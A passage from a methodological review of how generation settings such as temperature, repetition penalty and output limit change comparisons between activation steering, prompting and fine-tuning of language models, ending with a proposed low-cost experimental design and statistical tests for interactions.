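In the first task, the model received a short request like "Tell a story" and had to add one of 60 everyday concepts, such as carrots or golf, to its response. Prompting put a sentence like "You are an expert of carrots" before the request. Fine-tuning trained small LoRA matrices on 400 sentences about the concept. Three steering methods learned from the same sentences, contrasted with sentences about other concepts. CAA adds the average difference in activations between the two sets, much like the lighthouse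 recipe. ITI adds a vector taken from a classifier that separates the two sets. Linear AcT rescales and shifts the activations so they resemble those for texts about the concept.

In the second task, each method had to keep the models' answers harmless in response to prompts written to provoke toxic language.

Prompting and fine-tuning beat steering on the first task, producing texts that were more fluent and more clearly about the concept. On base models, steering could bring in the concept, but the text then became repetitive and strayed from the request. On instruction-tuned models, steering hardly worked, and most answers looked like those of the unsteered model. On the second task, all three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning. The ranking therefore reversed between the two tasks even though the decoding settings were the same.

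Different decoding settings might still have changed parts of this result. They could most easily have helped the steered base models, since loops account for some of their lost fluency. The instruction-tuned models had little damage to repair, but a top-p of 0.6 may have hidden some of the effect of steering. For example, steering might raise the probability of "carrot" from 1% to 15% at a point where the two most likely words have a combined probability of 65%. A top-p of 0.6 removes "carrot" with or without steering, so steering has no visible effect there. With a top-p of 1, the steered model would produce "carrot" about one time in seven.

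The steering may also have been too weak. Macocco and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings with a small grid search but report no search for steering strength, though they recommend one for ITI and Linear AcT. Steering can work on instruction-tuned models. The AxBench models are also instruction-tuned, and on the smaller one Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method got a higher concept score than prompting.

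The toxicity result has a different weakness because the judge was told to rate only toxicity and ignore coherence. A model that kept repeating a harmless word would get full marks. The published fluency scores come from the concept task, so they don't show how readable the detoxified answers were. Steering may well be better at removing toxicity, but some of its lead could come from incoherent answers.

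### Why perplexity misses loops

Many steering papers use perplexity to check that the text is still fluent. Macocco and colleagues tested this on the concept task by comparing perplexity with the judge's fluency marks. The rank correlation was 0 across 48 combinations of model and method (counting no intervention as a method). Errors by the judge probably don't explain this, since it gave the same fluency mark as a human rater in 1,004 of 1,188 cases.

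A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, correlated at 0.81 with judged fluency. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, so repetition lowers it.

Repetition explains much of the contrast. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_n, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p_i)

If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. If the model instead falls into a loop after ten such tokens, and the other 90 each have a probability of 0.95, the perplexity drops to 1.4, which looks like a great improvement. But if every token is a word and the loop only reuses the first ten, the type-token ratio can't exceed 0.1.

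High perplexity is also ambiguous. The fine-tuned models often wrote ornate sentences with unusual words, which were improbable but fluent. Short texts can also have high perplexity because the model has little context for predicting them. Three of the printed examples show how misleading perplexity can be (the ratios come from word counts).

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
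| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about roots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The loop has the lowest (best) perplexity of the three texts, and the short question has by far the highest. This casts doubt on any steering strength that researchers chose for its low perplexity.

The type-token ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it isn't comparable between different output limits. A repetition penalty would also raise the ratio directly, whether or not the text improved. The ratio wouldn't detect harm like the broken JSON files that Hollows got with a strong penalty. The correlation of 0.81 comes from text generated without a penalty and may be lower with one.

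Macocco and colleagues suggest that conditioning methods might improve by maximising the type-token ratio during training. That seems risky, since a model could learn to avoid repeating words it should repeat.

### Steering strength and the option of doing both

In the summarisation study by Braun and colleagues, the ranking depends on steering strength and model size. They used difference-of-means vectors to steer thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as the models summarised messenger chats (SAMSum), news articles (NEWTS) and scientific papers (arXiv). The goals included a more positive or negative tone, simpler or more complex language, and a focus on one topic. They report the output limits but no temperature, top-p or penalty, so readers can't tell how much the decoding settings encouraged repetitive loops.

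To check their automatic measures, they had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1. These are its ratings for steering towards simpler language:

| Steering strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
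| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Steering at a strength of 0.5 achieves the full gain in simplicity with almost no loss of fluency. At a strength of 2, the summaries are less simple and only half as fluent. Whether steering appears to ruin summaries therefore depends on which strength the experimenter tests.

Some of the damage at high strengths is repetition, which a repetition penalty might reduce, but the penalty has no obvious way to prevent invented facts. When Braun and colleagues read 25 news summaries per setting, they found 4 contradictions of the source from the unsteered Llama 1B. Steering it towards a negative tone raised this to 10, and towards a positive tone to 9. For Llama 8B, the count rose from 1 to 3 with negative steering and 4 with positive. The samples are small, but it is plausible that a model steered to sound positive about bad news may invent some good news.

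Whether steering works better than prompting depends on how much loss of text quality is acceptable. On Llama 1B, an instruction to emphasise positive outcomes raised the sentiment of the summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering reached 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Steering therefore had a larger effect than prompting only at strength 2, which also lowered the quality of the text, whereas prompting barely affected quality.

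Prompting caught up with steering on larger models. Braun and colleagues found that both methods became more effective with size, but prompting improved more. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting improved with size while steering became less effective. The results for steering differ, perhaps because only one of the studies reports a range of steering strengths.

Steering and prompting can be combined, and the combination did best. On Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5 in either direction. With a matching instruction in the prompt, a strength of 0.5 was enough. If quality falls with strength roughly as in the table above, the lower strength does only slight damage and avoids a serious loss of fluency.

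Combining prompting with steering looks less favourable when compared with steering alone at the same steering strength, because the combination then has a larger effect and often reduces text quality more. Comparing them at the same size of effect is more useful, since someone who wants a cheerful summary cares about its tone and quality, not the strength setting. Braun and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether it would beat the combination.

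### Better SAE features, and a lower temperature

SAE steering did badly in AxBench, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributes this partly to the choice of features. Researchers usually pick a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, but a feature that detects a word in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about that word. One feature in Gemma-2 2B responds to the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, strengthening a feature for hair produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

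To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature's vector promotes most when they pass it straight to the model's output layer. They then strengthen the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the probabilities for the next token. For the highest-ranked token on the list, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

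(1 − r/V)·p

and subtract the same quantity without steering. The result is the output score. If "hair" becomes the likeliest next token with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. No token is sampled at this stage, so the temperature used for generation can't affect which features score well.

They tested this on the larger AxBench model, Gemma-2 9B, by dropping features with low output scores:

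| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as published in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Selection accounts for only part of the nearly threefold gain over AxBench that Arad and colleagues describe. Their unfiltered run, in the second row, already scores well above the first row, and that difference makes up 29% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31. Selection then multiplied the unfiltered score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

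They suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because of different test instructions or an unstable judge. Their appendix lists several other differences, including temperature.

| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 0.7 |
| Output limit | 128 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Strength chosen by | the judge's overall score | a formula based on concept words and perplexity |
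| Overall score | harmonic mean for each answer, then the average | average of each mark, then the harmonic mean |

The lower temperature may have made the steered text more fluent, but we can't tell by how much, because everything else in the table except the output limit also changed.

The last row could matter more than the temperature. Suppose one answer gets marks of 2, 2 and 0, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's marks, so both answers score 0 and the average is 0. Averaging the marks first gives 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, and it raises the score most when a method often gets a 0 for one of the marks. Louapre's steered answers, which scored 0.44, would have scored 1.00 this way. Arad and colleagues average over only five answers at a time, which should make the effect smaller, but the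 published scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 had no such increase.

Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the SAE average, while the averages for the other methods still cover all 500 concepts. In a separate random sample of features, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60%. The remaining concepts may also be easier for LoRA and prompting.

None of this refutes the main idea. In the new run, features with high output scores steered better at both layers, and decoding, judge and scoring were the same for all features. The comparison with LoRA and ReFT-r1 is much less secure. It would require running all the methods on the remaining concepts, with the same temperature and averaging method.

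*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the view that feature selection matters. Across several methods and tasks, it finds that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering. SAEs can split one concept across several features, so including the related ones may improve the selection.

### New labels for old features

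In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen still selected features but also relabelled them. They ran posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2 9B and matched SAE features with the tags users had given the posts. For example, a feature that fires mostly on posts tagged "baseball" gets the label "baseball". They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches per forum.

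On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. In one example, a model steered with an "alcohol" feature scored 1.5 out of 2 for an answer that correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking.

The paper doesn't report the temperature, penalty or output limit, but decoding probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their old labels and got scores close to those in AxBench. If a change of decoding had made SAE steering much better, those features should have improved too. Arad and colleagues' unfiltered run doesn't provide the same evidence against a decoding effect, because its scores did rise.

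Part of the improvement came from the new labels. Prompting also scored higher with them, presumably because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of the original AxBench concepts. LoRA might have improved too, but its score comes from the old concepts, so the claim that SAE steering is "on par with LoRA" compares steering on easier concepts with LoRA on harder ones. The gap between steering and prompting is more informative because both used the new labels, and it mostly closed on the concept score.

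Jørgensen and Hansen found only a modest benefit from the output score, and their features steered well even without it. Arad and colleagues, however, found a large effect at layer 20. Perhaps a feature that closely matches a common tag usually also makes the model write about it, so filtering again by output score removes few features.

They also wrongly say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features in AxBench. Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, so choosing strengths individually can't explain the higher scores.

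The method didn't carry over to Llama-3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer well with SAEs. The judge also made mistakes, such as giving a concept score of 0 when a "cavalry" feature turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and when a "spain" feature produced code with Spanish text. Such errors could lower steering's score more than prompting's, because steering often expresses a concept indirectly. A small trial with students found no clear evidence of this bias.

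### Several settings at once

None of the studies discussed here varies several generation settings across steering, prompting and fine-tuning in one design. Each covers only part of it:

| Study | Methods compared | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|
| Macocco and colleagues | steering, prompting, fine-tuning | output limit, in a check without published figures |
| Belitsky and colleagues | steering, no intervention | greedy decoding or sampling |
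| Rafailov and colleagues | two kinds of fine-tuning | temperature |
| Chuang and colleagues | DoLa, ordinary and contrastive decoding | repetition penalty |
| Louapre | steering | temperature and penalty, changed together |

Adding up the effects from separate studies wouldn't fill the gap, because the effect of one setting can depend on another. A repetition penalty may help a steered model more at a low temperature, where the model has more trouble getting out of loops. Suppose a steered model scores 0.6 at temperature 1 without a penalty. Lowering only the temperature might reduce the score to 0.5, and adding only a penalty might raise it to 0.65, but doing both might raise it to 0.9. Someone who tested each change separately and added the effects would expect about 0.55 from the combination, and might never try it.

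## Which settings count as fair defaults

Steering papers have no common default for decoding settings. The table below covers twelve of them, including nine already mentioned. Of the other three, *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) steers a model only for a short span starting at the last prompt token. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses steering to interpret what narrow fine-tuning has changed inside a model, and *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) applies it to skills such as Python coding.

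| Work | Reported settings | Gap or peculiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | temperature 1, top-p 0.3, frequency penalty 1, 40 tokens | the limit is for the wedding test |
| Wu and colleagues | temperature 1, no penalty, 128 tokens | no scores for the other settings they tried |
| Macocco and colleagues | temperature 1, top-p 0.6, no penalty, 100 tokens | no figures for the check at 300 tokens |
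| *UniSteer* | temperature 0 or 1 depending on the test, 256 or 512 tokens | top-p and penalties missing |
| Louapre | temperature 1, later 0.5 with repetition penalty 1.1; 256 or 512 tokens | temperature of the main comparison missing |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | temperature 1.1 | strength chosen at temperature 1.2 |
| Belitsky and colleagues | greedy, plus sampling with each model's own settings | sampling settings differ between models |
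| Herbster and colleagues | temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9, 1,024 tokens | no mention of a penalty |
| *Steering by Influence* | temperature 1, top-p 0.3, top-k 50, repetition penalty 1.2, 32 tokens | very short texts |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, 200 tokens | no mention of a penalty |
| Zhu and Zhu | greedy, 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the task | no mention of a penalty |
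| *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* | greedy | 36 steering strengths, from 0 to 50 |

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. No two rows match. ActAdd and *Steering by Influence* come closest, with the same temperature and the same unusually low top-p, but they use different kinds of penalty.

Settings can also change within a paper. *UniSteer* runs its test of character traits at temperature 1 and its AxBench test at temperature 0. On Llama-3.2 1B, steering with a difference of averages scores 67 on the trait test and LoReFT scores 21, but LoReFT is far ahead on AxBench. The change of task probably explains most of this reversal, but the temperature also changed, so the two effects can't be separated.

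### When the user sets nothing

A paper that doesn't mention a penalty may still have used one, because the software fills in whatever the experimenter leaves out. The documentation of three widely used programs gives these defaults:

| Software | Temperature | Top-p | Repetition penalty | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's library | greedy | not used | none | 20 tokens |
| vLLM | 1 | 1 | none | 16 tokens |
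| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1, over the last 64 tokens | none |

Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer. Its default temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and output limit differ from vLLM's, so someone who tries a steered model in Ollama and then repeats the experiment in vLLM changes all four settings unless they set them explicitly.

The defaults in the table apply only if nothing overrides them, and the model's own settings often do. Developers usually publish recommended settings in a configuration file alongside the weights. Hugging Face's library loads this file automatically, and vLLM uses it by default when the user passes no sampling settings. Models in Ollama's library can also carry their own settings.

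The generation config file for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B sets temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 and a repetition penalty of 1.05. Switching to greedy decoding in Hugging Face's library disables the first three settings but not the penalty. *UniSteer* tests this model at temperature 0 and doesn't mention penalties. If its code loaded this file, it applied a mild repetition penalty to Qwen but none to Llama, whose file doesn't set one.

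The chat template can also add hidden differences. Belitsky and colleagues noticed that Llama's template inserts the current date into the system prompt, and they removed the date so that the prompt wouldn't change from one day to the next.

The statement "We used the default settings" therefore doesn't identify a configuration. Being the default also doesn't make a setting fair, and researchers have at least four different ideas of what makes settings fair.

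### One configuration for every method

The simplest default is to give every method identical settings. This shows which method scores higher under those settings. Its main advantage is that nobody can favour a method by giving it more suitable decoding than the others.

ActAdd's comparison with prompting, which took the prompting results from an earlier paper, shows the danger of not doing this. Turner and colleagues state in their reproducibility notes that the earlier results used top-p 1 and no frequency penalty. ActAdd ran with top-p 0.3 and a penalty of 1. These are the results on the OPT model:

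| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.134 | 8.9 | presumably 0.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| Prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 1 |

The instruction alone is unlikely to have made the text six times as improbable. Two other methods whose results Turner and colleagues copied from the same source also have perplexities above 50 on this model, which suggests that the wider sampling is the main cause. The model used to measure perplexity had also changed, because OpenAI had discontinued the older one. Prompting also appears to make the text more toxic than no intervention does, perhaps because the prompt itself increased toxicity or because top-p 1 allowed toxic words that top-p 0.3 would have excluded. The comparison between ActAdd and the unsteered model is more trustworthy and shows a much smaller improvement.

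The two papers differ in more than decoding. Turner and colleagues found that the unsteered model turned negative reviews positive more often than it turned positive ones negative, even under the earlier paper's settings. The earlier paper had reported similar rates in both directions.

Someone still has to choose the shared settings. Turner and colleagues fixed theirs before the experiments began, so they couldn't have chosen them based on the results. Their top-p later seemed odd to them, so they asked an outside researcher to find good settings for the unmodified GPT-2 XL without telling him theirs. He chose temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.5. When they reran all their example texts with these settings, the effects persisted and even looked more impressive to them.

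Other researchers could also choose decoding settings by searching on the unmodified model, so that no method's score affects the choice. The chosen settings may still suit prompting better than steering. If the unmodified model rarely loops, the search is unlikely to add a repetition penalty, which a steered model may need.

Identical settings can also put one method at a disadvantage. AxBench limits every answer to 128 tokens. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* suggests that this may underestimate prompting, and tests prompted models from two Gemma families at several limits. On average they scored highest at 768 tokens, so the 128-token limit kept prompting below its best. Whether it also distorted the ranking depends on how well steering would score at 768 tokens.

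Zhu and Zhu used greedy decoding throughout, which raises a similar question. They found that steering a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's general abilities. If steering every token causes more loops, greedy decoding would exaggerate its disadvantage, and sampling might narrow the gap.

### The settings users will meet

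A company choosing between a steered model and a prompted one wants to know how each will behave in its product, so the relevant settings are the ones its customers will get. Wu and colleagues defended temperature 1 on similar grounds. The developer's recommended settings are another common stand-in for normal use. Their advantage is that the experimenter didn't invent them and the developer has presumably tested them on that model. Belitsky and colleagues used the recommended settings for their sampling runs, and used temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50 for any model without a configuration file.

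Developers recommend decoding settings only for the models they release. Nobody publishes a recommended temperature, for example, for Llama with a lighthouse steering vector added at layer 13. For a steered or prompted model, the only recommendation available is the one for the original model, whereas a fine-tuned model often has its own.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' comparison of coding agents, the recommended temperature was 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for DeepSWE, its fine-tuned version. Running each model at its recommended temperature compares them fairly as finished products. But if someone added a steered Qwen3-32B and ran it at the inherited 0.6, it would be using a temperature chosen for the unsteered model, while DeepSWE would be using one chosen for DeepSWE. If the steered model then did worse, its temperature might be the reason.

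The settings users meet also vary. People run the same open model in Ollama with a penalty, in vLLM without one, and through commercial services whose settings they may never see. An experimenter who justifies a choice of settings by typical use should say which users they mean.

### Each method at its best

Researchers who want to know what each method can achieve should let it use the settings that suit it. A steered model may need a penalty that a prompted model doesn't, so testing both without one could understate what steering can do. A longer search finds better settings, so a method's best result is hard to interpret without knowing how many settings were tried.

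Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the score as a function of the tuning budget. The experimenter scores many randomly chosen configurations and then calculates the best score to expect from only n of them:

E(n) = Σ_v v · [F(v)^n − G(v)^n]

F(v) is the share of configurations that score at most v, and G(v) is the share that score less than v. The bracketed term is the probability that the best score in n random tries is v.

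Suppose two in ten steering configurations score 1.2 and the rest, being too weak or too strong, score 0.2. Half the prompts score 0.8 and half 0.9. The expected best scores are:

| Configurations tried | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 0.90 |

Prompting scores higher with up to five tuning tries, and steering scores higher with six or more. Both results are correct. Steering can reach a higher score, but prompting is the better choice for someone who won't do much tuning. Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover in real data on a sentiment classification task, where a simple logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to ten tries and a neural network did with more.

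The table also shows how much unequal tuning can change results. If one laboratory tries ten configurations of this steering method and another tries one, the first can expect 1.09 and the second 0.40. Even a laboratory that tries five can expect only 0.87. Schaeffer and colleagues found imbalances of about these sizes in the min-p dispute, and min-p's advantage disappeared when tuning budgets were equal.

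Steering papers have similar imbalances. Belitsky and colleagues tuned four cache steering settings for each model and benchmark: two strengths, the number of example pairs used to build the vectors, and the number of worked examples in each prompt. For ordinary activation steering, they searched over the layer and one strength, trying between 9 and 21 combinations per model, and fixed the rest. Cache steering scored higher in 19 of 24 greedy comparisons. With Llama-3.2 1B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, it led by 1.2 points, but changing only the number of worked examples moved its accuracy between 52.4% and 55.8%. Ordinary steering used five worked examples throughout, and it might also have improved if that number had been tuned.

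*UniSteer* makes the search budgets hard to compare. It lists the values searched for its own method, such as five guidance strengths on AxBench. For three of the older methods, it mentions a search on validation questions but not how many values were tried. For steering with a difference of averages, it mentions a strength but no search.

Small differences in the number of configurations tried for each method do little harm. Herbster and colleagues tried five strengths at each of 80 layers for their fixed vector (400 configurations) and seven for each selective method (560). If all the configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the larger search's best score would be only about 0.1 standard deviations higher by luck.

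Equal budgets can also mislead, because one method's tries may all fall outside its useful range. Zhu and Zhu used 50 held-out examples to tune ordinary steering over nine layers and four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the activations. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment, the useful range was around half that length. A search with these four strengths would have skipped it, going from a vector too weak to notice at 0.1 to one that produced gibberish at 1. A fourteen-word prompt has no such narrow range, so testing four prompts against four strengths would favor prompting even though the budgets were equal.

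*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* spaces its steering strengths more finely, in steps of 0.1 between 0.5 and 2. It saves computation by stopping a run once the model's accuracy falls below 5% of normal, so most of the computation goes to strengths at which steering might work.

A uniform search makes a comparison more even, but it can also remove a step that a method's inventors considered important. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used the same search over layers for five steering methods, replacing the selection procedures that some of them came with. Even with the same search, a different method had the best ratio of intended effect to side effects on each of the three models when the goal was to reduce false statements.

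Finally, which setting is "best" depends on the rule for choosing it. Zhu and Zhu take the configuration with the strongest behaviour among those that keep at least 80% of the model's general ability. *UniSteer* averages the score in its trait test only over answers that a judge rates above 40 out of 100 for coherence. With 200 answers per trait, a very strong setting that leaves 20 coherent answers averaging 90 would beat a weaker one with 200 coherent answers averaging 80. Tuning for that score would therefore select the setting that makes 90% of answers incoherent. A penalty that made some of those answers coherent might lower the score, if they showed the trait less strongly than the original 20.

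### Results across a range of settings

Researchers can report results at several decoding settings instead of defending one. Rafailov and colleagues did this by plotting results for DPO and PPO against temperature. Readers can then look up the setting they care about and see whether the ranking holds or reverses across settings.

Testing across a range of decoding settings is the most informative of the four approaches, but it also takes the most work. AxBench needs 70,000 judged answers per steering method for each task. Testing three temperatures, each with and without a penalty, would raise that to 420,000, because the search for a steering strength must be repeated for each combination. Turner and colleagues' rerun with a second configuration is a compromise that takes much less work. It can't cover the whole range, but it can reveal when a result depends on one unusual setting.

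Averaging over a range of settings can mislead. Suppose steering scores 1.2 at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1 but drops to 0.2 at 1.5, while prompting scores 1.0 throughout. Prompting has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.95, only because the range includes 1.5, and steering wins at every temperature the company would consider using. An experimenter can choose a range to favor one method as easily as a single setting, so the reasons for the range's limits matter.

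Comparing methods at many settings also means that some small differences will reverse by chance. If prompting leads by 0.01 at one temperature and trails by 0.01 at the next, the sensible conclusion is a tie.

### Choosing by purpose

No configuration is fair for every purpose, and most of the disagreement goes away once the purpose is clear.

A test meant to inform a deployment decision should use the product's own settings, including its system prompt and output limit. The experimenter should choose the steering strength and the prompt under those settings. If the company can add a penalty for a steered model, the test may include one, but the penalty counts as part of the steering method, and the company has to accept its side effects on code or structured text. If the final settings aren't known yet, the developer's recommended settings are a reasonable substitute.

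A comparison of methods at their best should give each one an equal tuning budget that covers decoding settings as well as steering strength or prompt wording. With three temperatures, two penalty settings and 14 strengths, steering has 84 configurations, and prompting has the same number if 14 prompts replace the strengths. A random sample of these is enough for the calculation by Dodge and colleagues, which estimates the best score expected at each tuning budget. The resulting curve is more useful than the two highest scores because it shows how much tuning each method needs to perform well. The methods should have identical decoding settings in this comparison only if the search selects the same ones for each.

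In a study of mechanism, for example one testing whether a vector makes the model more likely to mention lighthouses, a penalty can distort the result because it changes which words appear for reasons unrelated to the vector. Sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 1 and no penalty uses the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding suits an experiment that follows one answer step by step, though it hides changes that don't alter the most likely token. With either method, the settings should be the same with and without steering.

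Some mechanism studies can reasonably use settings that would be unusual elsewhere. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether a fine-tuned model's activations reveal what it was trained on. It takes the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text, then steers with that difference and checks whether the output resembles the training data. Here, temperature 1.1 is harmless as long as the text stays readable, and choosing the steering strength at 1.2 probably leaves a small margin for readability. Results at these temperatures would be a poor basis for deciding whether a company should steer or prompt its model.

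## How to design and report the comparison

A small team with one open model and one graphics card can test whether a ranking of steering, prompting and fine-tuning depends on the generation settings. The design in this section needs about 34,000 generated answers and costs less than $200 at the prices assumed here.

### Three methods under six settings

The team fixes a main setting before it generates anything, then changes one thing at a time. The main setting here is plain sampling, but a team testing methods for a product would start from the product's own settings.

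| Setting | Temperature | Repetition penalty | Output limit | Base system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | none | 512 | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Greedy | 0 | none | 512 | same |
| Lower temperature | 0.5 | none | 512 | same |
| Mild penalty | 1 | 1.1 | 512 | same |
| Longer limit | 1 | none | 1,024 | same |
| Second system prompt | 1 | none | 512 | a few paragraphs from a real product |

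Top-p stays at 1 throughout. The penalty doesn't apply to words in the prompt, because otherwise it could suppress the prompted model's first mention of the concept. The prompted model always gets its instruction in addition to the base system prompt.

A penalty may matter more at a low temperature, so a team worried about loops could add a seventh setting with temperature 0.5 and a penalty of 1.1, as Louapre used. This would add about a sixth to the work.

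The team also needs more than one concept, since a result about lighthouses may not hold for politeness or C syntax. If it uses 40 concepts, each with five prompts for tuning and ten for the test, it needs 600 different prompts. Alpaca-Eval has enough, with about 800. Each method answers the 400 test prompts once under every setting.

The comparison includes the unmodified model's answers to the same prompts, because that model may already show the target behaviour. When Pres and colleagues tested steering towards truthfulness, the unsteered model already favoured the truthful continuations.

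### Tuning again under each setting

Each method gets eight candidates per setting. For steering, the candidates are strengths between 0.1 and 1 times the average length of the activations, at a layer fixed in advance. For prompting, they are prompts that differ in more than phrasing, for instance in whether they include examples. For fine-tuning, the team trains LoRA matrices at two learning rates and saves four checkpoints from each run.

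Every candidate answers the 200 tuning prompts, and the best one under each setting is then tested. Using one winner for all 40 concepts makes the choice much less noisy than in AxBench, but some concepts get a strength that doesn't suit them. With the standard deviation of 0.7 assumed earlier, the standard error falls from 0.31 to about 0.05.

Tuning at the longer limit requires no extra generation, because the team can generate the main tuning answers with a limit of 1,024 tokens and have the judge score each one twice, once in full and once cut off at 512 tokens.

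| | Calculation | Generated | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 3 methods × 8 candidates × 200 prompts × 5 or 6 settings | 24,000 | 28,800 |
| Test | 3 methods and the unmodified model × 400 prompts × 6 settings | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Total | | 33,600 | 38,400 |

At 400 tokens per answer, the model writes about 13 million tokens. If the graphics card produces 500 tokens per second and rents for $3 an hour, that takes seven and a half hours and costs about $22. Fine-tuning adds 80 training runs, which cost about $20 in total if each takes five minutes.

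*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the open model Qwen3-235B at $0.09 and $0.55. If each judge call reads 900 tokens and writes 100, judging everything would cost $144 with GPT-5.4 and about $5 with Qwen. Making three separate calls per answer, one for each mark, would roughly triple these costs.

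### Testing whether the gap changed

For each test prompt, the team calculates how much the gap between two methods differs between two settings:

d = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂)

For each prompt, d = (A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂), where A₁ and B₁ are the scores of methods A and B under setting 1, and A₂ and B₂ are their scores under setting 2. The interaction is the average of d over all prompts. Suppose that on the bread question, steering scores 0 under the main setting and 1.2 with the penalty, while prompting scores 1.5 under both. Then d = (0 − 1.5) − (1.2 − 1.5) = −1.2.

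In a hypothetical result for all 400 prompts, the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of 0.8 under each setting, and d has a standard deviation of 1.1. Dividing by √400 gives standard errors of 0.04 and 0.055. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

| | Steering | Prompting | Steering − prompting | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
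| Main setting | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 | −0.23 to −0.07 |
| Mild penalty | 1.02 | 0.97 | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
| Interaction | | | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |

The interval for the interaction excludes zero, so the penalty helped steering more than prompting. But steering's lead of 0.05 with the penalty could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that steering is better in that setting. To claim a reversal, the team would need to show a clear lead for prompting without the penalty and for steering with it.

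Comparing the first two rows without calculating the interaction can mislead. If the differences had been −0.10 and −0.05, only the first would have been significant. The interaction would have been −0.05, with an interval from −0.16 to +0.06, so the data wouldn't have shown that the gap had changed. A reader who looked only at which differences were significant might still conclude that the penalty had closed the gap.

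They wouldn't show that the gap was stable either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests for this, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A team could do the same by running the prompted model twice under the main setting. A clear difference between the two runs would point to an error in the code or the analysis.

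### Prompts that belong together

The intervals in the example treat the 400 prompts as independent, but ten of them share each concept. If steering works badly for politeness, it probably works badly on all ten politeness prompts. With m prompts per concept and a correlation ρ between their values of d, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the interval for the interaction widens to [−0.35, −0.05]. With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the interval just includes zero.

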